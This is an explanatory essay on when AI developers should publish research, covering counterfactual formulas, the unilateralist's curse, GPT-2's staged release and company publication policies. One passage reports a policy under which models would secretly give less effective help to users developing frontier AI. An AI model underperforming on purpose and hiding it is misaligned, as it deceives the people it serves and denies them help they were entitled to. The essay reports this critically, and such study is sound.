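The danger of a race is greatest while developers have a milestone but no limit. Pachocki named the range in which he expects new capabilities but did not propose a value at which developers should first stop. At the 2026 rate of progress, OpenAI would reach that range within about four months of publishing the figures.

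## Estimating what a publication would change

Pachocki judged that OpenAI's figures were worth publishing despite the help to competitors. To check a judgement like this, a developer has to compare what would happen if it published with what would happen if it didn't. The difference is the publication's counterfactual effect. The effect on rivals may be large for a minor result that nobody else was looking for, but is almost zero for a valuable one they would have found a week later.

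### A formula and an invented example

A developer can measure the benefit and the harm of publishing in months and combine them in one formula:

net benefit = S − w × (T × p × k)

S is the number of months by which publication would bring forward safety work or public preparation, such as new rules or repaired software. The part in brackets is the expected speed-up for rivals. T is how many months they would need to find the result without the publication, p is the chance that they would use it, and k is how much each month of earlier access speeds up their work as a whole. k is 1 if the result was the only thing holding rivals back, and close to 0 if they would still be waiting for chips. w is how much a month of speed-up for rivals matters compared with a month of safety gain.

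Suppose a developer has found a better way to detect faulty graders in reinforcement learning. The figures here are invented. Rivals would need 8 more months to find the method themselves, and there is a 25% chance that they would use it. If k is 1, the expected speed-up for rivals is 8 × 0.25 = 2 months. The developer expects publication to bring safety work forward by 1.5 months. If the developer gives both effects equal weight, the net benefit is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 months, so it should keep the method private.

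The developer then hears that a rival is already working on the problem and will probably solve it in 4 months. The expected speed-up falls to 1 month and the net benefit becomes +0.5 months, so the developer should publish. The decision depends on whether rivals are more or less than 6 months away from the result.

| Assumptions | Speed-up for rivals | Safety gain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
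| Rivals need 8 months | 2 months | 1.5 months | −0.5 |
| Rivals need 4 months | 1 month | 1.5 months | +0.5 |
| Rivals need 4 months and would then publish | 1 month | 0.75 months | −0.25 |
| Rivals need 4 months, and speed-up counts double | 1 month | 1.5 months | −0.5 |

In the third row, the rival would publish its own version in 4 months. Safety researchers would also get the method then, so the developer's publication gives them at most a 4-month head start. If the safety gain halves along with the rivals' gain, the developer should still keep the method private. The decision reverses in the second row only because the rival would have kept its discovery secret.

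The expected speed-up can also be a misleading measure of risk. A 25% chance of an 8-month speed-up has the same expected value as a certain 2-month speed-up, but it may be far more dangerous. If officials need 6 months to prepare for a new capability and expect to have 10, a 2-month speed-up still leaves them enough time, but an 8-month speed-up leaves them only 2 months. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly compares how long new capabilities take to reach deployment with how long it takes to assess them and respond. It adds that a slow response doesn't always leave people unprotected, because existing restrictions may already cover the new capability.

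The weight w therefore depends on when the lost months would fall. The economic model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) allows for harms becoming harder to reduce as a technology spreads, which would make time before a wide release especially valuable. A developer should give less weight to speeding up rivals if it expects them to test their models for a year before release than if it expects them to release immediately.

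### Inputs that nobody can measure

A developer never sees what would have happened if it had chosen differently, so it can't measure T even afterwards. In 2023, for example, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-4 described safety tests of whether the model could act on its own, run by ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* (2023) reports that this description inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, by his own account. Auto-GPT was a popular program that let a language model pursue a goal through a series of steps it chose itself.

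The publication clearly influenced someone building more capable systems. But ARC Evals thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway, partly because LangChain, a toolkit for building such programs, had already developed independently. If so, T was short and the publication changed little. Nobody can confirm this, and ARC Evals took the risk seriously enough to significantly redact its next report.

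Past discoveries give some idea of how quickly others would find an unpublished result. Christiano notes that several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting within two months of GPT-3's release. Simple ideas that anyone with access to a model can try will probably spread whether or not they are published. Less obvious ideas may take much longer, even now that AI agents do research. The AI company Prime Intellect gave research tasks to agents that had no internet access and ran on models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. No run produced a fundamentally new method, and the ingredients that worked all resembled published ones. This suggests that a rival's agents could quickly recombine published ideas but might not soon find an unpublished one on their own.

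The chance that rivals will use a result is also hard to estimate. A company that adopts a competitor's method has little reason to announce it, so the developer rarely learns how often its earlier publications helped rivals. The developer also can't easily estimate k without knowing what else is slowing its rivals down.

Researchers can be too optimistic about how much a publication will improve safety. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. For only 8 of them had the researchers disclosed the flaws they found to those responsible, limited access to their tools, or given defenders advice specific to language models. Of the 31 papers that acknowledged the work could be misused, only 7 took one of these steps. Counting generic advice to defenders raises the total from 8 to 17. Defenders might still learn something from the other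 papers, but a general statement that research will help them is weak evidence that it will.

A safety result can also be wrong. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a small pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Ten papers coded by one person can't show how common the problem is. Still, a developer that expects a 1.5-month gain if its method works, but is only 60% sure that it works, should enter 0.9 months in the formula.

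### How a developer's interests affect the estimate

Because the inputs are so uncertain, a developer can reach almost any answer without stating anything clearly false. It can justify publishing an impressive result by saying that rivals would have found it soon, or justify keeping a profitable method secret by saying that rivals are far behind and would certainly use it. Employees may make both arguments sincerely, since they know how hard their discovery was and may also want credit for it.

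Academic researchers have different incentives, because their careers depend on publication. Safety groups also have a reason to overestimate the value of their research when they ask for funding. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities*, a post on LessWrong, describes an inconsistency that can result. Some people believe they can easily improve a neglected ability that would help safety research, such as philosophical reasoning. When asked whether this would also speed up AI development, they answer that companies have already invested so much that one more project would make little difference. But if the same ability also helps ordinary AI research, a project that easily improves it should speed up that research too.

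A developer can test its reasoning by using the same estimate of T for every decision about the same rivals. If it told investors in spring that it was a year ahead, it should not claim in autumn that a competitor would find the same kind of result within weeks. It can also write down a range for each input before calculating the answer. In the invented example, an honest range for T might be 3 to 10 months, which gives a net benefit between +0.75 and −1 month, so the estimate does not settle whether publishing would help.

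Someone with no stake in the result could also check the inputs. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee* describes a body that was meant to hold ARC Evals accountable for the risks of its work, including the risk that full details of its test methods would help people develop harmful capabilities. Navaie proposes a formal procedure for deciding disputes about information hazards, along with four levels of disclosure. Outsiders can catch a biased argument, but like the developer, they don't know how far rivals have got. Developers can set standing policies so that they don't have to argue each case from the beginning.

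### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

The formula covers only the danger of faster rivals. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out a framework for assessing deliberate misuse in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They asked when publishing research prevents more misuse than it enables, and left other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, for a separate judgement.

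How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or hearing it from one another, and whether they could understand and apply it. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a result but not to find it themselves.

Who falls in this zone depends on what the developer releases. An original insight mainly helps highly skilled groups that had almost reached it. Working code helps people who could not have written it from a description, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train one. The same applies to rival developers. A company just behind the frontier gains most from learning why a method works, while a much weaker company may gain only if it gets the finished model.

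Defenders, too, benefit only if they lacked the knowledge and can use it. Enough people also have to work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to reach everyone at risk at an acceptable cost.

Software flaws usually meet these conditions. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers can also find many flaws without help, so secrecy offers limited protection. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore thought publishing a flaw often improves security, provided the software's maker has had time to fix it.

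In other fields, defenders have no easy way to counter what a publication reveals. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out the master key for a whole building from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key. Nuclear research is an even clearer case, because the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help anyone build a better shelter.

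Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers had taken their publishing habits from software security without checking whether they suited AI. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 model because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Critics of the delay also drew on software security. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that attackers could easily build one too, and one of them objected that software security researchers often wait only about a month before disclosing a flaw.

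Many misuses of AI exploit social habits, which a software update can't fix. Shevlane and Dafoe described criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. People can't stop trusting familiar voices, because that trust is almost always useful. A program that detects artificial speech would help only if someone ran it on ordinary calls, which would cost money, invade privacy and raise false alarms.

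Attackers can also use a detector to make their text harder to detect. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, partly to help people detect such text. When they used their detector to discard the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless they trained the detector on many such articles. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter text in the same way.

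Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and would do so more often than publishing computer security research. Their argument applies best to fraud, propaganda and biological weapons. But defenders can still repair software flaws that an AI model finds, and Anthropic followed software security practice with Mythos Preview.

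Even in software, AI may change the balance. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported signs that AI was finding flaws in large numbers. If maintainers can't keep up, published flaws will stay unpatched longer and help attackers more. But attackers with similar models can also find more flaws themselves, so they learn less from each publication. The speed of repair would then matter more than the decision to publish.

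### Whether "someone else will publish it" is a good reason

Researchers often argue that publishing a dangerous result does little harm because another group will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave this consideration out of the estimate. They want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make, rather than what difference their own paper makes.

Five laboratories might hold the same result, each expecting the others to publish it within a month. Each then calculates that its own publication would do almost no harm, so all five publish. None of them would have wanted this outcome, and the prediction comes true only because they all relied on it.

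T still belongs in the formula despite this argument. If rivals would discover a method through their own research, a norm against publishing would not stop them, so the developer should count the date when they would find it. It should be more careful about counting the date when another researcher, facing the same choice, would publish. Where competitors can't agree on any norm, though, refusing to publish may do nothing but delay defenders. A developer could estimate the effect both with and without publication by others, and look for an agreement if secrecy is better only when others also withhold.

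*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) relies partly on this kind of argument. It measured how people can get an AI search engine to cite their material by choosing where and how often to post it. The researchers acknowledged that manipulators could use the findings, but decided to publish because companies already sold such services, defenders needed the measurements more than attackers did, and secrecy would leave policymakers without evidence. They withheld their templates for generating the posts.

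The researchers' first reason is stronger than a prediction that someone will publish, because they had evidence of an existing market. The second depends on whether search companies act on the measurements. Withholding the templates also denied help to less skilled manipulators, who would gain most from a ready-made tool.

### Speeding up protective work first

A developer can also influence which kinds of research advance first. Differential progress means speeding up protective work relative to dangerous work. *Differential technology development* (Wen, 2024) quotes Bostrom's proposal to slow technologies that threaten humanity's survival and accelerate those that protect it. The order matters even if both kinds eventually arrive. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an outbreak than after it.

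Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, recommend giving priority to technologies that defend people against a danger, make a dangerous technology safer, or replace it with a less risky one. They cite low-emission energy as a precedent, since society has deliberately advanced it to limit climate change. This approach works only if someone can foresee what each technology will do and can speed up or delay its arrival. Sandbrink et al. think both are sometimes possible.

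Estimating what a publication would change makes the decision clear for a filter for biological requests or a faster chip, but much less clear for a result that helps both safety and capability, such as a better grader. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* suggests judging such work by how much it speeds up AI compared with how much safety it adds. A comparison at equal compute can partly measure this ratio, but it can't predict what other people will do with the method.

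According to *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, whether research does good overall depends on what other research surrounds it. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* likewise argues that the effect of a safety idea depends on who receives it and how they apply it. A company that has paused training to repair its graders might use a better grader mainly for safety, while a company in a hurry might use it to start its next training run sooner. The same method's ratio of safety to acceleration could therefore change after publication.

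The LessWrong post against differential acceleration goes further, arguing that safety and capability often share the same obstacles. For instance, AI systems do poorly on questions whose answers nobody can check, which limits both alignment research and other AI research. The post gives the example of asking a model to "think step by step", which looked like a modest way to get better answers but helped lead to reasoning models. The writer would reconsider if someone showed that a language model had improved at an ability through a mechanism that didn't also help elsewhere.

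Defence may also fail no matter how early it starts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technology, because it would have to work against every weapon of mass destruction, and some future weapons may be much easier to build than to stop.

Economic models do not all support slowing down. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a world in which large organisations use the newest science for protection, while small and potentially dangerous groups get access to it T years later. If science grows at a rate g each year, the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is proportional to:

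(1 + g)^T

Over a 10-year delay, growth of 2% a year gives a factor of 1.22, and growth of 5% gives 1.63. Faster science increases both kinds of capability, but it also widens the defenders' lead.

Publication can remove this advantage by shortening the delay. If it raises growth from 2% to 5% but cuts the delay from 10 years to 4, the factor is again about 1.22. The model also assumes that the large organisations are the safe ones. That may be reasonable when the danger is a terrorist with a laboratory, but not when a frontier developer might lose control of its own model.

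### Christiano's argument for sharing what models can do

Paul Christiano supported publishing information about language model capabilities even though he expected this to speed up AI. In July 2023 he headed the organisation that included ARC Evals, and he wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* at that team's request, though he spoke only for himself. He wanted researchers to share the tasks they used to test models, the results, descriptions of models' strengths and weaknesses, and some details of how to build agents. His "wild guess" was that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI.

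Christiano thought the main danger over the next few years was surprise. A company that underestimates its model will not protect it well enough against theft, and may wrongly assume that the model can't recognise a test. Governments also respond largely to what AI can do. He believed that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent.

He expected rivals to gain less. Researchers who work with models every day already know roughly what the models can do, while officials and the public depend on published evidence. Many companies were also already building AI as fast as they could, so shortages of chips and trained staff would limit the effect of more enthusiasm.

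Christiano also argued that some of the lost time would come back, because companies that improve agents now use up easy improvements they would otherwise have made later. He guessed that a day of acceleration through better agents would give back half a day, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.9. He thought a day when AI was very powerful would be worth about twice as much as a day in 2023, because researchers could study real failures and governments would be more attentive. On these estimates, the half day regained offsets the day lost, so w in the formula is close to zero.

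The calculation depends on when the acceleration happens. Now that AI helps to build AI, a developer that speeds up its rivals may be losing the later, more valuable days of AI development, with less time left to recover them. Christiano's reasoning therefore supports more caution about acceleration now than it did in 2023. It still supports warning the public, since governments need accurate information more when capabilities change quickly.

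Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because they worked through steps that people could read. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the replies. He expected developers to train agents with reinforcement learning on whole tasks, which would move more of the planning inside the model, where people can't check it.

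Habryka's prediction on this point looks better than Christiano's now that developers have turned to reinforcement learning and GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is sparse. Habryka still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall, and Christiano replied that the case for public understanding did not depend on agents being safe.

Another commenter thought the main question was what people would try anyway. If someone is about to release a dangerous kind of agent, it is better for the same design to be tested carefully first. But a tester who builds a better agent than anyone else would have made may create the danger. Testers often can't know in advance which case they are in, especially when they work hard to get the best performance from a model.

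Publishing scores might also lead companies to compete for the highest one to show that they have the most capable model. One commenter who feared this would happen with ARC Evals' tests suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all models. Officials would learn what AI could do, but customers could not use the results to rank companies. ARC Evals had already published something similar, the number of agents that completed each task. But an overseer who wants to know which company needs stricter safeguards would also need each model's results.

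Secrecy can harm safety researchers too. A commenter said that programs like Auto-GPT had surprised many people working on alignment, although some insiders had expected them. AI developers talk to each other constantly, but safety researchers who avoid discussing capabilities may prepare for the wrong systems. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to protect the long-term future, collected similar warnings in its digest of writing on information hazards. Over time, a secretive group loses outside criticism and becomes more tolerant of waste and bad decisions. These harms build up slowly and are easy to miss when estimating the effects of a single publication.

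The same digest gives an important reason to wait: a developer can publish a secret later but can't make published information secret again. If the developer expects to learn within a month how close its rivals are, a short wait may be better than deciding on today's guess. But delay can also do irreversible harm when the information would let people prevent an attack.

Christiano's case is strongest for test results and descriptions of what models can do. He did not extend it to methods for training more powerful base models, and one reader concluded from the post that developers should keep those private. Details of agent design fall between the two, because they help people both interpret a result and reproduce it.

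### When several people hold the same secret

The estimate becomes harder to trust when several developers hold the same result and any of them can release it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that such a group will release information too often, even if everyone wants what is best for the world, because the developer most optimistic about publication decides for all of them.

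In their model, each holder estimates the value of releasing the information, makes a random error, and releases it if the estimate is positive. If q is the chance that one holder wrongly favours release, the chance that at least one of N holders does so is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

Suppose releasing the information would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the holders' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each holder then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking release would do good. The chance that at least one of them releases the information is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten.

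The hydrogen bomb may be an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked it out and published it, because they believed that secrecy let a small elite decide nuclear policy without public scrutiny. This small group's decision overrode that of every government involved. Bostrom and colleagues did not claim to know whether it was a mistake.

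"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a principle of conformity, under which each holder of the information becomes less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias toward release. Holders can do this by sharing their reasons, although that may be risky when the information itself is the danger. They can also take a majority vote or imagine how one would go. A holder who can't contact the others can still ask what it would mean to be the only one in favour of release. In one version of the paper's model, if there are two holders, each should release the information only if they estimate its value above 0.54. With four holders, the threshold rises to 1.

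The most serious objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with the same access would probably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answered that the vote might include outsiders affected by the decision, and that people may remember successful acts of defiance better than harmful ones. The same problem arises inside an AI company, where everyone who knows about a danger may also own shares. A vote among employees would then give too little weight to the public's interest in a warning.

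Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to check for the curse before she funded research on what language models could do. She explained in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (2023) that she expected the work to speed up AI but thought the benefits were greater. She asked 47 experienced people who worked on catastrophic risks from AI whether the project would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, four had no idea and one leaned negative.

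The survey is good evidence that Cotra was not unusually optimistic among her peers. It is weaker evidence that they were right, because people in one small field may share the same mistakes. Many respondents were also unsure. Nate Soares, a prominent pessimist about AI, answered that he had no idea, because tests might give people a false sense of security and nobody had a workable plan for responding to dangerous results. Habryka thought a $5 million training run on agents would be bad, but that experiments costing less than $1 million were probably good. Cotra disclosed that she was married to Christiano, and ARC Evals could not apply for the money.

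The opposite error occurs when publication needs everyone's consent, because the most cautious holder then decides. Bostrom and colleagues compared this to the veto in the United Nations Security Council, where one permanent member can block a resolution that all the others support. The calculation is the same with the signs reversed, so if release has a true value of +1 and any of four holders can block it, they will wrongly keep the information secret about half the time.

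Developers may publish too little even when nobody has a veto. The model behind the unilateralist's curse assumes that everyone who holds the information cares only about the common good and makes independent errors, but frontier developers share a financial reason to keep valuable training methods private. Four companies could all have a method that would make every AI system safer, and all decide not to publish it. The curse is therefore more worrying for information that brings its publisher credit or customers than for information that would weaken its commercial lead.

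Needing consent to publish can be a particular problem for outside evaluators. Suppose an evaluator tests models from four developers and promises to publish only if all four agree. One developer that overestimates the danger, or dislikes its score, can then block all the results. If the evaluator instead needs each developer's consent only for that developer's own results, a refusal removes a quarter of the evidence, and the evaluator can tell readers which company refused.

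## Rules AI developers have used to decide what to publish

Estimating the effect of each publication separately takes time, and a developer may treat two similar results differently because different people assessed them. A standing rule is quicker and more consistent. For example, if a developer releases a system card with every new model on launch day, its staff don't have to argue about whether or when to publish one as the launch approaches.

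A rule also offers some protection against self-interest. People who write it in advance don't know which results it will cover, so they can't easily shape it to release flattering results and bury embarrassing ones. If the rule is published, outsiders can compare the company's conduct with it. But with a vague exception for "sensitive" work, the company regains most of its discretion, and even a precise rule will sometimes lead to the wrong decision because its writers couldn't foresee every result.

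### MIRI's policy of keeping research private

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the dangers of very powerful AI, adopted one of the strictest rules in November 2018. MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) called it "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

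Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, explained that nobody could tell in advance whether an insight about alignment would also help people build AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower bound for each result, so that users know how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and an alignment insight of this kind would be safe to share widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to invent methods that can. It might take years to discover which kind an insight was, so Soares favoured potentially very long delays before publication.

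He also thought that secrecy helped people think. MIRI's researchers tended to avoid ideas that might be dangerous, but they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could discuss an idea first and judge its danger only when someone wanted to publish it.

MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruits, donors and outside critics would see less of its work, and other researchers might waste time rediscovering its results. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that the experiment was useful if only to show what such a step led to. The experiment has shown outsiders little, because they can't assess results that MIRI never released. In 2018 MIRI chose research over outreach, but the *MIRI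 2024 mission and strategy update* describes a shift to policy and outreach, for which secrecy is much less useful.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would withhold the full model, its training data and its training code because people might use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version and promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

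In May OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" for publishing a family of models gradually, so that people could study the effects of each before the next one appeared. The February announcement hadn't mentioned stages.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
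| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI itself decided when to release each size of GPT-2, after considering how easily that size produced coherent text, how soon others might copy it, and what evidence of misuse had appeared. It also gave four research organisations early access to the larger models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release*, Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, in order of size. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the next largest, OpenAI became more willing to release it. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda.

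Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, gave OpenAI's own assessment of the nine-month delay. They had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no sign that anyone was building tools for it. They thought press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, so OpenAI's warning may have created some of the interest in misuse that it was monitoring. They also acknowledged that they couldn't observe governments or sophisticated criminals.

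The lack of visible misuse doesn't show that the delay worked, since GPT-2 may not have been very dangerous. The model also wasn't hard to copy. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. In *OpenGPT-2*, the replication from Brown University, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued that a delay protects people only if the model is difficult to replicate.

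OpenAI's example persuaded some people to hold back their own models. A student in Munich who had planned to publish his copy of GPT-2 changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and the groups behind Grover and some of Hugging Face's models also withheld their larger versions. By November, however, others had released models larger than GPT-2, and OpenAI finished its staged release mainly to give the field a complete test case.

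Solaiman and colleagues recommended better ways for AI organisations to talk to one another, because OpenAI hadn't known whether or how soon others would publish similar models. Staged release also depends on security. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

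### What the GPT-4 report left out

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) describes what the model can do but discloses very little about how OpenAI built it. It states that GPT-4 is a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture, including the model's size, or about the hardware, the amount of training compute, the construction of the dataset or the training method.

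OpenAI withheld details about GPT-4, including its size, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. But readers can't tell which omissions served safety. The model's size, for example, would have helped a rival plan its own model but been of little use to a criminal.

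Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, defended the secrecy on safety grounds. According to FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, he said OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research openly, because nobody should give away AI that might become extremely powerful. The competitive motive would have led OpenAI to leave out the same information.

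The report did reveal one result that would interest builders. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code soon after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It fitted their results to the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and c is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove. The numbers a and b determine how the rest falls as compute grows. OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's total, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 had used.

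OpenAI argued that developers should predict a model's abilities before training it because this helps them make decisions about safety. A reliable forecast also makes an expensive training run a less risky investment. OpenAI was therefore publishing a result that served both safety and capability while withholding details relevant to capability. OpenAI's perplexity figures of November 2026 came from the same kind of test.

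### Google's limits on research papers

Google adopted a more openly commercial rule. In February 2023, Jeff Dean, its longtime head of AI, told his staff to hold off sharing their work outside the company, according to Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, which quotes The Washington Post. Google had published nearly 500 studies since 2019, and its managers were concerned that some had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT. Researchers could now publish a paper only after Google had a chance to use its findings in products, according to FOX Business.

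In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter limits on publishing at Google DeepMind. *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) says they included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) says the embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research.

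A reviewer who refuses approval can block a paper indefinitely, while an embargo only delays it. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind had held back studies in which Google's own models performed poorly and studies that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Customers and regulators could use both kinds of study, and a rival would not necessarily learn from either how to build a better model.

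In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release a project like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein shapes, as readily under the new rules. But AlphaFold is a scientific tool, and the reported embargo covers only some papers on generative AI.

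The limits may also have driven researchers away. The data company Zeki told Nolan that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers suggested that the publication rules had weakened DeepMind's appeal. Staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the value of shares in rival companies. The largest group of leavers over the past year, 25%, went to Anthropic. Anthropic also limits publishing, so the freedom to publish was probably not their main reason for moving.

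### The companies' policies in 2026

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* set out the company's policy in 2023, separating capability research from its other work. Anthropic generally keeps capability research private and publishes the rest, though it does not publish every safety result. By 2026 it had added the system cards, the regular risk reports and the four grounds for redaction in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In December it made an exception to its usual secrecy about capability by publishing its pretraining losses and a rough figure for training compute.

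Anthropic has also limited what its models tell customers about building AI. Willison (2026) relayed a June Wired report about a policy in the system card for Claude Fable and Mythos. Under the policy, the models would recognise requests for help developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and kept the limit, but promised to make it visible. A safety researcher who trains models may need the same help as a rival developer, so the limit can affect both.

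OpenAI's closest equivalent to a general rule is a sentence in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles. In it, the company predicts that safety and security concerns "will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards will become more important. In practice, OpenAI publishes system cards and selected research but reveals little about how it builds its models. It made an exception for the perplexity figures, citing the need for shared limits.

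Google has not announced an end to the limits that the Financial Times reported. In August 2026 it decided to move 90 people who assess the risks of its models out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. Some of them feared losing independence and access to the developers, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Helen King, the vice-president who leads them, said that publishing research outside Google would remain important and that the company would support it.

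### Three defaults for uncertain cases

These policies reflect different views about what to do when nobody knows whether a publication will do harm. Some people would publish unless there is strong evidence against it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) makes a case for releasing GPT-2, although its writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released it. Some alignment researchers would allow secrecy only for a result that improves AI more than a typical conference paper does, works on real systems at scale, is not already known in the field and has no particular value for safety.

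Supporters of this view argue that ideas are plentiful but most fail, so the valuable knowledge is which ones work. A researcher outside the leading companies is unlikely to discover that by accident. Such researchers also tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, because they can't see what the companies already know.

One objection is that an idea can be important long before it works. In a world with aeroplanes but no rockets, inventing rocket fuel wouldn't make any aeroplane faster, so a rule based only on improvements to existing machines would allow the inventor to publish immediately.

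MIRI and others would withhold a result unless its benefit is clear. Like some critics of interpretability research, they expect an idea that helps with both alignment and capability to mostly speed up capability. A narrower concern about misuse can also justify caution. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* supported OpenAI's 2019 decision to withhold its full model because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people relied heavily on social media for the truth.

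Critics of secrecy reply that nobody can align AI without thinking about how AI works, and that people who are afraid to publish an idea soon become afraid to think about it. Soares saw the same fear at MIRI but responded by keeping research private. This may produce more ideas, but fewer outsiders will see them and notice the mistakes.

The right default depends partly on the stakes. If a harmful publication would do four times as much damage as a harmless one would do good, a developer should publish only if it is more than 80% sure that the result is harmless. If the damage and the benefit are equal, the threshold falls to 50%. People who agree about how likely harm is may therefore still disagree about defaults because they disagree about how bad the harm would be.

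The OpenAI Charter and Anthropic's 2023 statement take a third approach, which is to share safety research and keep capability research private. This helps people who work on safety without helping competitors, and it gives a quick answer when work clearly belongs to one category.

A rule to publish safety work and withhold capability work fails when one piece of work is both. Anthropic counts reinforcement learning from human feedback as safety research, while critics blame it for drawing billions of dollars into AI. Under the rule, such a method should be both published and withheld. Someone therefore has to choose a label, and may call the work safety research to get credit for it or capability research to protect a company's lead.

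A developer could classify work that serves both safety and capability by its main effect, but it would then have to estimate what publication would change. This would make its decisions slower and less consistent, when it adopted a rule to make them fast and consistent. It can sometimes split the work, for example by publishing evidence of a fault in a grader and withholding the improved version. Splitting is much harder when the method is itself the safety result.

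### Safety research that companies keep from one another

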